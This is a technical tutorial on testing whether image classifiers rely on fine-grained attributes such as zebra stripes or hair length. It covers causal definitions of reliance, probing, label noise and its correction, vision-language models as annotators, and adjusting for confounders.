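# Testing whether an image classifier relies on fine-grained attributes such as hair length or stripes

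## What it means for a classifier to rely on an attribute

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the label with the highest score becomes the program's answer. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which process the pixels through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces the scores. The network learns from a large set of labelled pictures, and nobody specifies which features of a zebra should count. One therefore can't tell from a high score for "zebra" alone whether it came from the striped coat, the outline of the animal, the grassland behind it or something else in the photograph. Similarly, a classifier that sorts people by gender might respond to the face or to the length of the hair.

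A cue is anything in a picture that a classifier could use, such as the background, another object or an attribute. An attribute is a visible property or part of a thing that can vary within its category, while the category (zebra, person, tennis racket) is a label for the entire object. *Learning Visual Attributes*, an early paper on the subject by Ferrari and Zisserman, gives "red", "striped" and "spotted" as examples and notes that what a computer learns about zebra stripes is also relevant to striped shirts. *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) includes parts (has a wheel), shapes (is cylindrical) and materials (is furry), so that a system could report a spotty dog rather than just a dog.

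The distinction between a part and an attribute is partly a matter of convention. Maji notes in *A Taxonomy of Part and Attribute Discovery Techniques* that one can describe a bird with a single part, "red beak", or with a part, "beak", that has the attribute red. Either description works for a test if the tester chooses one before collecting results. Hair length is most naturally described as an attribute (long) of a part (hair).

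### Attribute against object, attribute against form

To ask whether a classifier relies on an attribute is to draw two contrasts, and they call for different evidence.

An attribute is distinct from the object that has it. Visual Genome, a dataset that Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) describe in *Connecting Language and Vision Using Crowdsourced Dense Image Annotations*, records the two separately. Its object labels can merge "man" into the more general "person", while attributes such as "yellow" or "standing" are attached to particular objects. A label for a whole object is too coarse to pick out an attribute like long hair. If a tester has only object labels and masks the person, a gender classifier's score will certainly change, but the mask removes the face, clothes and posture along with the hair, so the test can't show whether the classifier relies on hair.

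The other contrast is between the attribute and the object's overall form, or how its parts are arranged. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) distinguishes form from texture, which can look the same after its local pieces have moved around. A person can recognise a zebra from its silhouette, but the best-known evidence suggested that networks do not. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and Michaelis gave a standard image network, ResNet-50, a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The network's top prediction was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%.

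Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge that finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that a picture with two conflicting cues shows which one the network follows, but not how much it relies on either. They also note that the elephant skin covered the background and that such textures carried bits of contour with them. So they suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a ResNet-50 kept. It kept 80% when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the global outline. With a six-by-six grid, fine enough to break up the shapes of parts, it kept 28%, compared with 76% for human viewers. A modern training recipe raised the 28% to 62%.

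These figures come from 800 pictures, most of which the experimenters picked because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, and harder photographs might give different figures. They also don't settle whether a network relies on a zebra's stripes, since the smoothing filter preserves strong edges and may well leave bold stripes visible. They do support the view that a network can classify images without much of the global outline, and that the pieces it depends on may be about the size of an object part.

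### Present, encoded and used

A classifier relies on an attribute if it *uses* the attribute, meaning that its score depends on it. Writers often confuse use with two other properties, neither of which amounts to reliance. The attribute may be *present*, meaning that it correlates with the label in the data, or *encoded*, meaning that someone can read it from the network's activations.

Whether an attribute is present, and how strongly it correlates with others, depends on the images and not on the classifier. The correlation between wheels and metallic surfaces was 0.71 in the main dataset of Farhadi and colleagues, but 0.17 in a second dataset that included carriages. A network also does not necessarily use a strong correlation in its training images. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars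 from vertical ones on images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. They then switched the colour of each test bar without changing its position or width. The network's predictions stayed the same, so it was not using colour. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues had introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). These vectors are directions in the activations that separate examples of a concept from other images. A method based on them nonetheless gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

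To find out whether a network encodes an attribute, researchers usually train a probe, a small additional classifier that predicts the attribute from the network's activations. Probes succeed very easily, even on attributes irrelevant to the network's task. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to classify the shape, texture or colour of synthetic figures while the other two properties varied independently of the label. Training made the irrelevant properties harder to recover, but probes still recovered them at rates above chance. Probes also worked on untrained networks, predicting shape and texture on one set of letter figures with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. An untrained network has no task to use shape for, so the probe succeeds because the activations retain information from the pixels.

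*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example of a network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three intermediate values: *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. It then multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0, respectively, and adds the results to get its output. A probe can read *i* + *j* perfectly from the first intermediate value, even though that value could be replaced with any other number without changing the output.

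A classifier can also use an attribute that a probe reads poorly, and testers are more likely to overlook this. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a type of network that divides a picture into patches and keeps a separate set of activations for each, to count black squares and rectangles. They then copied the activations at one object's patch from one picture's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, yet copying could flip the answer from 1 to 2. One network tested on toy images can't show how common this pattern is, but it does show that a weak probe result doesn't rule out that a classifier uses an attribute.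 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which an intervention then has to confirm.

### Reliance as an average change in score

An intervention here means changing the attribute and measuring what happens to the score. Goyal and colleagues turn this into a definition: take the average score when the attribute is on, subtract the average score when it is off, and let nothing else differ. To that one can add that the comparison stays within a category, zebras with zebras and horses with horses. For an attribute *A*, a category *c* and a classifier that gives image *x* the score *f*(*x*),

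reliance on *A* within *c* = E[*f*(*x*) | do(*A* = 1), *c*] − E[*f*(*x*) | do(*A* = 0), *c*].

E stands for an average over images, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the attribute rather than sorting existing photographs by whether they show it. Without "do", the formula would compare photographs of long-haired and short-haired people, who may also differ in age, clothing and make-up. Any of those could be a confounder, a second property that varies with the attribute and could itself produce the difference in the classifier's output.

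The reason for staying within a category is much the same. Farhadi and colleagues worried that a wheel detector would learn "metallic" instead of "wheel", because nearly every wheel in their training pictures was on a metal vehicle. They chose image features that best separated cars with visible wheels from cars without, since both kinds of car are metal. With these features, the correlation between the predictions for "wheel" and "metallic" on the second dataset fell from 0.56 to 0.28. They were building attribute detectors, not auditing a classifier, but the same reasoning applies to an audit.

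This definition assumes that one attribute can change alone. Goyal and colleagues state this assumption and note that it can fail when two concepts exclude each other. Changing hair length also changes slightly more than length, because longer hair covers the ears and collar. The result also depends on how the change is made. Pasting a fixed picture of a car into a street scene is a different intervention from photographing the scene with a car in it, and the two may have different effects. Averaging can also hide reliance. If long hair raises the score in half the pictures and lowers it equally in the other half, the average effect is zero even though the classifier responds to hair in every picture. Finally, a classifier can rely on an attribute without its answer changing. If changing the attribute lowers the "zebra" score from 0.95 to 0.80, that counts as reliance under this definition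 even if "zebra" still has the highest score.

### A worked example with stripes

Suppose a tester has four kinds of picture and records the average score for "zebra" in each. The numbers are invented.

| | With stripes | Without stripes | Effect of stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Horse | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Effect of category | 0.40 | 0.38 | |

Removing a zebra's stripes lowers the zebra score by 0.55, and painting stripes on a horse raises it by 0.53, so the average effect of stripes is 0.54. Changing the animal from horse to zebra while leaving the stripes as they are raises the score by 0.40 with stripes and 0.38 without, or 0.39 on average. This second effect covers everything else that distinguishes a zebra from a horse in these pictures, such as the upright mane and the build. The classifier uses both the attribute and the category, so we can ask only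 how much each contributes, not which one it uses. Here stripes contribute more.

Ordinary photographs would not have revealed this. Real zebras have stripes and real horses mostly do not, so the photographs fill only two of the four cells. A classifier that used only stripes could show the same gap of 0.93 (0.95 versus 0.02) as one that used only the animal's build. Telling them apart requires pictures of striped horses and plain zebras, which somebody usually has to make.

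The average of 0.54 is informative here because stripes matter about equally for both animals, but an average can also hide a large difference between categories. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes test models built to depend on two attributes at once. Some of its bench detectors respond fully only to a bench that is both wooden and on a beach, while others respond fully to a bench that is either. A zebra classifier could work in either way, as invented scores again show. One that requires both stripes and a zebra's build gives 0.95 to striped zebras and 0.02 to everything else. One that needs only one of the two gives 0.02 to plain horses and 0.95 to everything else. The stripe effect averages 0.465 in both classifiers, but in the first it is 0.93 among zebras and zero among horses, and in the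 second it is zero among zebras and 0.93 among horses. Someone who only removed stripes from zebras would report that the second classifier does not rely on stripes. It is safer to give the effect for each category separately and to use the average only as a convenient summary.

### Whether relying on an attribute is a fault

Stripes are a *defining* attribute of zebras because they are part of what people mean by the word. We would expect a zebra classifier to use them, so relying on stripes does not make the classifier in the table a bad one. Hair length is a *proxy* for gender. Custom links the two, but plenty of people do not follow it, and nothing about being a woman requires long hair. Grassland behind a zebra is an *accidental* cue, which predicts the label only because of where people take their photographs. Proxies and accidental cues are both spurious cues, since they predict the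 label in the training data without defining it, and can fail elsewhere.

A classifier can also rely too much on a defining attribute. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), which deals with text classification, sorts features by how necessary and how sufficient they are for a label, and distinguishes features that are necessary but not sufficient from irrelevant ones. Stripes are close to necessary for a zebra but far from sufficient, since other things, such as shirts, can also be striped. The invented classifier gives a striped horse 0.55. If this is a defect, stripes have too much effect on the score, and the right repair would be to reduce that effect rather than remove it.

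Whether a classifier's reliance on a proxy or an accidental cue is a fault depends on the standard used to judge it. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed how machine-learning researchers justify calling a correlation spurious, and found that few appeal to the statistical meaning, that the relation is not causal. Researchers object instead that a cue is irrelevant to the task, that it will not generalise to new data, that a human would not use it, or that using it does harm. All four objections apply to the cue used by one pneumonia detector the paper discusses, which had learned to spot a metal token that radiology technicians place at the corner of an X-ray, in slightly different positions at different hospitals.

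The four grounds for objecting to a dependency lead to different conclusions about hair length. Hair length is, strictly speaking, irrelevant to gender, and a classifier that relies on it will generalise badly to places where men wear their hair long. But people also use hair as a cue, so human-likeness gives no clear ground for complaint. Misclassifying a short-haired woman does little harm if the program sorts holiday photos, but a good deal if it controls entry to a building. Farhadi and colleagues had already called a detector's learning of a correlated attribute "not necessarily undesirable", unless someone needs its output to mean what it appears to mean. Li and colleagues likewise aim to expose dependencies and leave it to the people who deploy a model to judge them.

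## Annotating images for attributes

To compare a classifier's scores on images with and without an attribute, a tester needs to know which images show it. For stripes or hair length, this usually requires people or a program to label every image. Each wrong label puts an image in the wrong group, which affects the result.

### Deciding what to record

The list of attributes to annotate should include the one under test and its likely confounders, such as age and make-up in a test of hair length. For zebras, the list might include the striped coat, the grassland and any other striped object in the picture.

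Each attribute needs a definition that settles the borderline cases. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 photographs from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces. The two agreed most about eyeglasses, differing only on three pictures in which the glasses sat on top of the head. They disagreed about hats in 14 pictures, mostly because nobody had told them whether a scarf or a visor counts. A definition of long hair has to cover ponytails, buns and hair tucked into a collar.

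Annotators also need a third answer besides yes and no, for attributes they can't see. Wu and colleagues introduced "information not visible" for faces that are partly hidden, for example by a microphone in front of the mouth. A hat or a tight crop can hide the length of someone's hair in the same way. Annotators should see exactly the crop that the classifier receives, since the classifier can't use hair outside the frame.

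Hair length is a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no label forces each annotator to pick a threshold. This is probably why the two annotators disagreed about straight hair in 369 of the 1,000 pictures and about wavy hair in 299. Recording several levels tied to landmarks is better: above the ears, to the chin, to the shoulders, and below the shoulders. The tester can merge levels afterwards but can't split them, and can also check whether the score rises steadily with length. Stripes are closer to yes or no, although a muddy coat may need a level in between.

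An attribute label can describe a whole category, an image or a single object. Images with several objects need object labels. For example, if a photograph shows a plain horse and a rider in a striped shirt, the image label "striped" is correct but doesn't identify which object is striped.

If the tester plans to hide or edit the attribute, annotators also have to mark where it is. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with fairly little manual work. A segmentation program outlined the whole object, a person drew a box around the attribute, and the pixels inside both were kept. This works well for a leg or a tail but less well for hair. A box around long hair also contains the face, so hair needs its own outline.

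The number of annotators each image needs depends on why they make mistakes. If each annotator is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority vote of five 99.1%. Voting doesn't help if they all misread the definition in the same way. Alzahrani and colleagues collected 25 answers per image, which is more than most testers can afford. Collecting three answers, and more when those disagree, is a reasonable compromise.

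### What the existing collections can answer

Several public collections already have attribute labels. They differ most in what a single label describes.

Animals with Attributes, a dataset Lampert and colleagues introduced in 2009, describes 50 kinds of animal using 85 attributes. Its purpose was to test whether a program could recognise an animal from a description. Each label applies to a whole species, so every photograph of a zebra counts as striped, even if its stripes are not visible. The labels therefore cannot be used to compare striped zebras with plain ones, because no zebra is labelled as plain.

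For Caltech-UCSD Birds, Wah and colleagues (2011) had people label each of 11,788 photographs for 312 attributes, such as a striped wing or a hooked bill. Two birds of the same species can have different labels, but many researchers discard this variation. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. The vote removes mistakes, but it also removes real differences in these attributes between birds of the same species.

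CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, and a professional labelling company labelled each image for 40 yes-or-no attributes. Ten of the attributes describe hair on the head, counting sideburns: bald, bangs, receding hairline, sideburns, straight, wavy, black, blond, brown and grey. None of the 40 describes hair length, so a tester who wants to know whether a gender classifier relies on hair length has to add those labels. The wavy and straight labels can't be used instead, because wavy or straight hair can be any length.

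Visual Genome labels individual objects, but its annotators described them in their own words, so an object without the label "striped" may still have stripes. Visual Attributes in the Wild (Pham and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by including explicit labels for both the presence and absence of 620 attributes. PACO (Ramanathan and colleagues, 2023) adds masks for objects and their parts, as RIVAL10 does for a smaller set of attributes. But most of PACO's 75 categories are household objects, so it would suit a comparison of striped and plain mugs better than one of zebras.

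| Collection | Attributes | One label describes | Use for the running examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes | 85 | a species | Has stripes, but gives every zebra the same label |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 312 | a photograph of a bird | Stripes on birds, if the tester keeps the original labels |
| CelebA | 40 | a photograph of a face | Hair colour and waviness, no hair length |
| Visual Genome | open-ended | an object | Finds striped things, but can't confirm plain ones |
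| Visual Attributes in the Wild | 620 | an object | Striped and plain objects of many kinds |
| PACO | 55 | an object or part | Striped and plain household objects, with masks |

### How accurate the labels are

CelebA is the most widely used face dataset, and researchers have examined its labels the most closely. In a study by Wu and colleagues, two annotators labelled 1,000 of its pictures and agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed on high cheekbones in 512 pictures, on pointy nose in 490 and on oval face in 466, about as often as if they had guessed at random.

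Raw agreement also overstates how consistently rare attributes are labeled. CelebA marks about 3% of faces as bald, and two annotators who each picked 3% of the pictures at random would still agree on 94% of them. Wu and colleagues corrected for this in another check. They found 5,068 pairs of CelebA images that show the same photograph of a face, perhaps with different brightness or other edits, so their labels should be identical. For each attribute, they counted the pairs with contradictory labels and divided by the number expected if labels were assigned at random with the same overall frequency. A result of 0 means perfect consistency, and 1 means consistency no better than chance. "Male" scored 0.005, blond hair 0.083, wavy hair 0.194, brown hair 0.226, straight hair 0.258 and pointy nose 0.425.

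Consistent labels can still be wrong, so Wu and colleagues also audited the 12 attributes on which people agree. For each attribute, two people relabelled at least 500 images that CelebA marks as having it and at least 500 that it marks as lacking it, and resolved their disagreements. Error rates often differed sharply between positive and negative labels. For baldness, 43.4% of the "bald" labels were wrong, compared with 0.4% of the "not bald" labels. For "mouth slightly open", 1.6% of the "yes" labels and 20.9% of the "no" labels were wrong.

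Some of these may not be careless mistakes. More than half of the "wearing necklace" labels failed the audit, but the auditors saw only cropped faces, and the labelling company may have seen the full photographs. Those labels are still wrong for a classifier that receives the crop.

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *MAAD-Face*, ran a smaller check of all 40 attributes. Three people examined 50 positive and 50 negative labels for each attribute. On average, 85% of the labels were correct, though the researchers treat their figures as indicators rather than exact values. This is better than the worst results of the audit, but still means that about one label in seven was wrong.

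### What label errors do to a result

Suppose a classifier gives an average score of *m*₁ to images that really have the attribute and *m*₀ to images that really lack it. The tester wants *m*₁ − *m*₀ but can sort the images only by their labels. Let PPV be the share of "present" labels that are right and NPV the share of "absent" labels that are right. (The names stand for positive and negative predictive value.) The group labelled "present" is a mixture, and so is the group labelled "absent":

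average score of images labelled "present" = PPV × *m*₁ + (1 − PPV) × *m*₀

average score of images labelled "absent" = (1 − NPV) × *m*₁ + NPV × *m*₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed difference = true difference × (PPV + NPV − 1).

If both shares are 0.9, the factor is 0.8, and a true difference of 10 points shows up as 8. If both are 0.5, the factor is zero and the labels contain no information. The factor also equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so it is easy to calculate for the attributes that Wu and colleagues audited.

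| CelebA attribute | "Present" labels that are wrong | "Absent" labels that are wrong | A true 10-point difference appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.7 |
| Grey hair | 17.0% | 3.8% | 7.9 |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% | 7.8 |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% | 6.0 |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% | 5.6 |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% | 4.2 |
| Wearing necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% | 3.9 |

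The average accuracy in *MAAD-Face* gives a factor of 0.70, since its sample had equal numbers of positive and negative labels. If a tester finds that goatees shift a score by 4 points, the real effect might be about 10, so a weak result for an attribute with noisy labels is poor evidence that the classifier ignores it.

Annotation errors distort the result most when the attribute is rare, even if the annotator is careful. Suppose an annotator correctly labels 90% of the striped animals and 90% of the plain ones. If half the animals have stripes, PPV and NPV are both 0.9. If only 5% have stripes, false alarms from the many plain animals outnumber the correctly labelled striped ones, and PPV falls to 0.32. NPV rises to 0.99, but the factor is now about 0.32, so the true 10-point difference appears as about 3 points. A tester therefore can't reuse PPV and NPV from one collection for another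 in which the attribute is more or less common.

Dividing the observed difference by the factor gives the true difference on average, but does not restore the lost precision. With a factor of 0.8, detecting the same effect with the same confidence takes roughly 1.6 times as many images.

### When the errors follow the category

The formula assumes that label errors are unrelated to the classifier's score. More precisely, among images that truly have the attribute, mislabeled ones must get the same average score as correctly labeled ones, and the same must hold among images that lack it. Occasional slips by tired annotators satisfy this assumption, but an annotator who infers the attribute from the category violates it and may make an effect appear where none exists.

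For example, suppose a gender classifier ignores hair entirely, giving every woman a "woman" score of 0.9 and every man 0.1. The test set has 100 women and 100 men, half of each with long hair, so the true effect of hair length is zero. Because the annotator expects women to have long hair and men to have short hair, they mislabel 20 of the short-haired women and 20 of the long-haired men. The images labelled "long" include 70 women and 30 men and have an average score of 0.66, while those labelled "short" average 0.34. The tester reports that hair length shifts the score by 0.32, even though PPV and NPV are both a respectable 0.8 and the formula gives an expected shift of zero.

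Comparing women only with women removes the problem here because all the women have the same score. The problem would remain if the annotator and the classifier both responded to how feminine a particular face looks. Stripes are also hard to test if the annotator labels every zebra as striped, because the tester then has no plain zebras for comparison.

People can make this mistake too, but it matters more now that programs do much of the labelling. The usual choice is a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and replies in text. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses one to list keywords for every training image, such as "male", "tie" and "glasses". It then counts how often each keyword occurs with each category and picks the keyword that is most informative about the category. No human checks the keywords. If the model adds "tie" because a man looks like a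 doctor, the count will exaggerate how often ties and doctors occur together. An attribute that the model doesn't list counts as absent, which is the same problem as in Visual Genome.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested how much vision language models rely on prior knowledge of an object instead of the picture when they answer questions. They used image generators to make pictures of 91 animals and add one leg to each, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also altered logos, for instance by giving Adidas a fourth stripe, and added or removed a star or stripe on national flags. People checked the pictures and rejected any that were poor or debatable. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

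Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question correctly on a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered animals, they counted the legs correctly 2.1% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers were the usual number. They counted the stripes on altered flags correctly 4.5% of the time. Their average accuracy across all seven kinds of picture, which included chessboards and optical illusions, was 17%.

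A tester would more likely ask a yes-or-no question, but that helped only a little. When Vo and colleagues asked whether the subject was the usual version ("Is this an animal with 4 legs?"), the models were right on 25% of the altered pictures. Telling them to answer only from what is visible raised counting accuracy by about 2 points. Repeating the question doesn't expose the errors either, so agreement between runs of one model can't replace a second annotator. Two of the models gave the same answer in 93% of repeated runs and, when asked, reported an average confidence of 91%, but they were right 18% of the time.

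### Results on 2026 models

Newer models do better on a newer set of pictures, though they are still far behind people. Alzahrani and colleagues made 554 pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one with an unusual count, such as a car with six wheels or a parrot with four legs. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open models Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. The models' average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, compared with 98.9% and 97.5% for people. When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual count 77% of the time.

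The rise from 17% to 49.5% does not measure a year's progress, because the test used four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing alone would score 25%, and many of the alterations were larger than a single extra leg. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning. Turning it on raised accuracy by about 4 points in the four open models they tried, but they did not test this with the two commercial ones.

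Their most useful result for a tester is that the models gave the usual count for 64–67% of the pictures with a part missing, compared with 22–36% of those with an extra part. If the same holds for other attributes, a model annotating a zebra without stripes will tend to label it as striped. Leaving the category out of the question doesn't solve this. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" changed almost nothing, because the model recognises the parrot from the picture.

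The same failure occurs with other attributes, though counting may be a special weakness. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) altered logos, clothing and the parts and typical features of common objects, as well as counts and brain scans. GPT-5's score fell from 78.3% on the original pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. This was a stress test, because the prompts mentioned the usual answer before asking the question. An annotation prompt normally wouldn't do that, and it shouldn't.

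Showing the model less of the picture helps somewhat. Removing the background raised the accuracy of the models that Vo and colleagues tested from 17% to 38%. In the newer set, blurring everything except the attribute added 4 points. Sun and colleagues found that cropping and enlarging images helped the commercial models but had little effect on several open ones, or made them worse. A tester can try cropping but has to check that it helps the model being used.

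None of these benchmarks measures how often a model gets hair length wrong. They use pictures that contradict strong expectations, such as five-legged dogs, and long-haired men are far less unusual. A quick check can mislead because the models label ordinary pictures well. If 2% of a collection resembled the altered pictures of Alzahrani and colleagues and the rest resembled the ordinary ones, overall accuracy would drop only from 91.6% to 90.8%, and a random sample would probably not reveal the difference. But a reliance test depends on that 2%, because it would include the zebras without stripes and the short-haired women, which a model is most likely to get wrong if it labels from expectation.

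### Attribute predictors that look in the wrong place

Instead of questioning a vision-language model, a tester can train a small network, called a probe, on human labels to predict the attribute. There is some evidence that this avoids the problem. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy. The complete model, including its language component, was 50% accurate and answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The information seems to have been present in the encoder's output but overridden by the language component. However, every five-legged picture had been through an extra round of editing, so the probe may have relied partly on traces of that editing.

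That reservation applies widely, because a trained predictor can be accurate about an attribute without using the part of the image that shows it. The best-known cases are concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict a set of attributes from the image and then choose the category from those predictions alone. This is supposed to make them easy to interpret, since one can see, for example, that a bird was classified by its black wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) used saliency maps to find which pixels influenced each attribute prediction in models trained on Caltech-UCSD Birds. The pixels often had no meaningful connection with the attribute. Saliency maps have faults, but *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman et al., 2024) reached a similar conclusion by changing parts of the input that should not matter to an attribute,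 which often changed the predictions for it.

The training labels partly explain this. After the majority vote, every crow in the bird collection is labelled as having black wings, so a network can predict "black wings" perfectly by recognising a crow from its bill. Training does not penalise it for ignoring the wings. If such a network were used to annotate images, its attribute labels would actually indicate the species.

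Wrong labels can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues corrected the "mouth slightly open" labels in CelebA and trained the same networks on the old and the new versions. For one of these networks, they compared average heat maps. The map centred on the mouth after training on the corrected labels, but had no clear focus there after training on the originals. Networks trained on the original labels still scored about 94% when tested on labels from the same source, but only 85–86% on the corrected ones. They had learned the labelling company's habits, including its errors, which could not be detected from accuracy on the original labels alone.

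A tester can check for this before using a predictor by covering the hair in a few hundred pictures, which should make the predicted length uncertain. Covering the clothes or the background instead should not change the predicted length.

### A workflow with a human-labelled sample

Labelling everything by hand is expensive, and relying on machine labels alone is risky. Wu and colleagues combined the two when they corrected CelebA. They labelled a small set of images by hand, trained several classifiers on random subsets of it, ran the classifiers on the remaining images, and grouped those images by how many classifiers agreed. People audited a sample from each high-agreement group, and a group passed if its error rate was below the 5% target. People labelled the small groups with low agreement, and large groups that failed went into another round. In total, people labelled 60,858 images,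 30% of the collection. The audit is essential because classifiers trained on the same labels can share their mistakes, just as repeated runs of a vision-language model do.

A reliance test needs fewer images than that, but the sample has to suit the comparison. Here is one way to do this for hair length.

1. Write the definition, with example pictures for each level and for "not visible". Have two people label about 200 images independently, and revise the definition until most of the remaining disagreements are true borderline cases. If they never get there, choose another attribute.

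2. Label the whole collection by machine, using the same crops that the classifier receives and a question that doesn't mention gender.

3. Sort the images by gender and machine label, and draw a random sample for human labelling from each of the resulting groups. Rare groups, such as men labelled long-haired, need as many checked images as common ones, or all of them if there are few. The people who check should see neither the machine's label nor the classifier's score.

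4. Work out PPV and NPV separately for women and for men. With 200 checked images in a group and a PPV of 0.9, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

5. Test the assumption behind the formula. Among women whose hair is truly short, compare the classifier's average score for those the machine labelled correctly and those it labelled "long". Do the same for truly long hair, and for men.

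If the scores in the last step are about equal, the tester can use all the machine labels and divide the observed difference by PPV + NPV − 1. For example, if this factor is 0.8, an observed difference of 8 points becomes a corrected difference of 10. If PPV and NPV are each estimated from 200 checked images, the uncertainty in the factor alone gives a range of roughly 9.3 to 10.8.

If the scores differ, the formula no longer applies. The tester should calculate the difference from the human labels only, weighting each checked image by the number of images it represents. If a group has 5,000 images and people checked 200, each of the 200 counts 25 times. The result is less precise because it uses hundreds of images instead of thousands, but it doesn't depend on how the machine made its mistakes.

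## Comparing scores across annotated groups

The easiest test of reliance uses existing photographs. The tester sorts them by whether they show the attribute and compares the classifier's scores for the two groups. The weakness of this observational comparison is that long-haired and short-haired people differ in more than their hair, so most of the work goes into making the groups alike in other respects. Ordinary photographs don't allow this comparison for stripes on zebras.

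### Splitting the images

The tester compares scores within each category, long-haired women with short-haired women and long-haired men with short-haired men. If the tester pooled the genders, most of the long-haired people would be women, and the comparison would mainly measure whether the classifier can recognise a woman. *Fair Facial Attribute Recognition via Group-Decoupled Vision Transformer with Mask-Guided Correlation Suppression* (Huang, Li and colleagues) uses the same four groups to train fairer classifiers.

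For each group, the tester records the number of images, the error rate and the average score for one label, such as "woman", which must be the same for both genders. A classifier that uses long hair as a sign of being a woman will give a higher "woman" score to long-haired people of either gender.

Suppose annotators have labelled 1,000 photographs of women for hair length and make-up, and half of the women have long hair. The average scores for "woman", invented for this example, are as follows.

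| | Long hair | Short hair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up | 0.95 (400 images) | 0.93 (100 images) | 0.02 |
| No make-up | 0.80 (100 images) | 0.78 (400 images) | 0.02 |
| All women | 0.92 (500 images) | 0.81 (500 images) | 0.11 |

In the bottom row, the score is 0.11 higher for long-haired women than for short-haired women, but 0.09 of that difference comes from make-up, which is a confounder here. Of the long-haired women, 80% wear make-up, compared with 20% of the short-haired women. Among women with the same make-up, hair length makes a difference of only 0.02.

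### Adjusting for other attributes

The table is an example of stratification. The tester divides the images into strata that share the same value of the confounder, takes the difference within each stratum and averages the results:

adjusted difference = Σ *w*ₛ × (average score with long hair in stratum *s* − average score with short hair in stratum *s*)

The weights *w*ₛ add up to 1 and are usually each stratum's share of all the images. Here both are 0.5, so the adjusted difference is 0.02. If the effect of hair varies between strata, the adjusted difference depends on the weights, so the tester should state which weights were used.

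Reweighting gives the same result by counting some images more than others. Each long-haired woman with make-up counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, and each long-haired woman without it counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. For short-haired women, the two weights are swapped. Make-up is then equally common in both groups. Very large weights are a sign that a few photographs determine the result.

In matching, the tester pairs each long-haired woman with a short-haired woman who has the same make-up, age group and so on, and drops anyone without a match. Matching on make-up alone would produce 200 pairs here and discard 600 of the 1,000 images. Anyone can look at the pairs and judge whether they are alike, but the result describes only the kind of people who could be matched.

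All of this becomes harder as the list of confounders grows, because ten yes-or-no attributes already make 1,024 strata. One solution is to match on a propensity score, which is the predicted probability that someone has long hair given all their other recorded attributes. Another is regression, which fits an equation to all the images at once:

score = *a* + *b* × (long hair) + *c* × (make-up) + *d* × (age) + …

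*b* is the adjusted effect of long hair. This equation assumes that long hair adds the same amount to the score regardless of the person's age or whether they wear make-up. A tester who doubts this can add an interaction term between long hair and make-up.

Adjusting for some variables can make the comparison worse. Adjusting for age is useful because age may affect both a person's hairstyle and the score. But long hair covers part of the face, so adjusting for the visible area of the face would remove some of the effect that the tester wants to measure. CelebA's "attractive" label is also a poor choice, since annotators may have judged it partly by the hair. No method can adjust for an unrecorded confounder.

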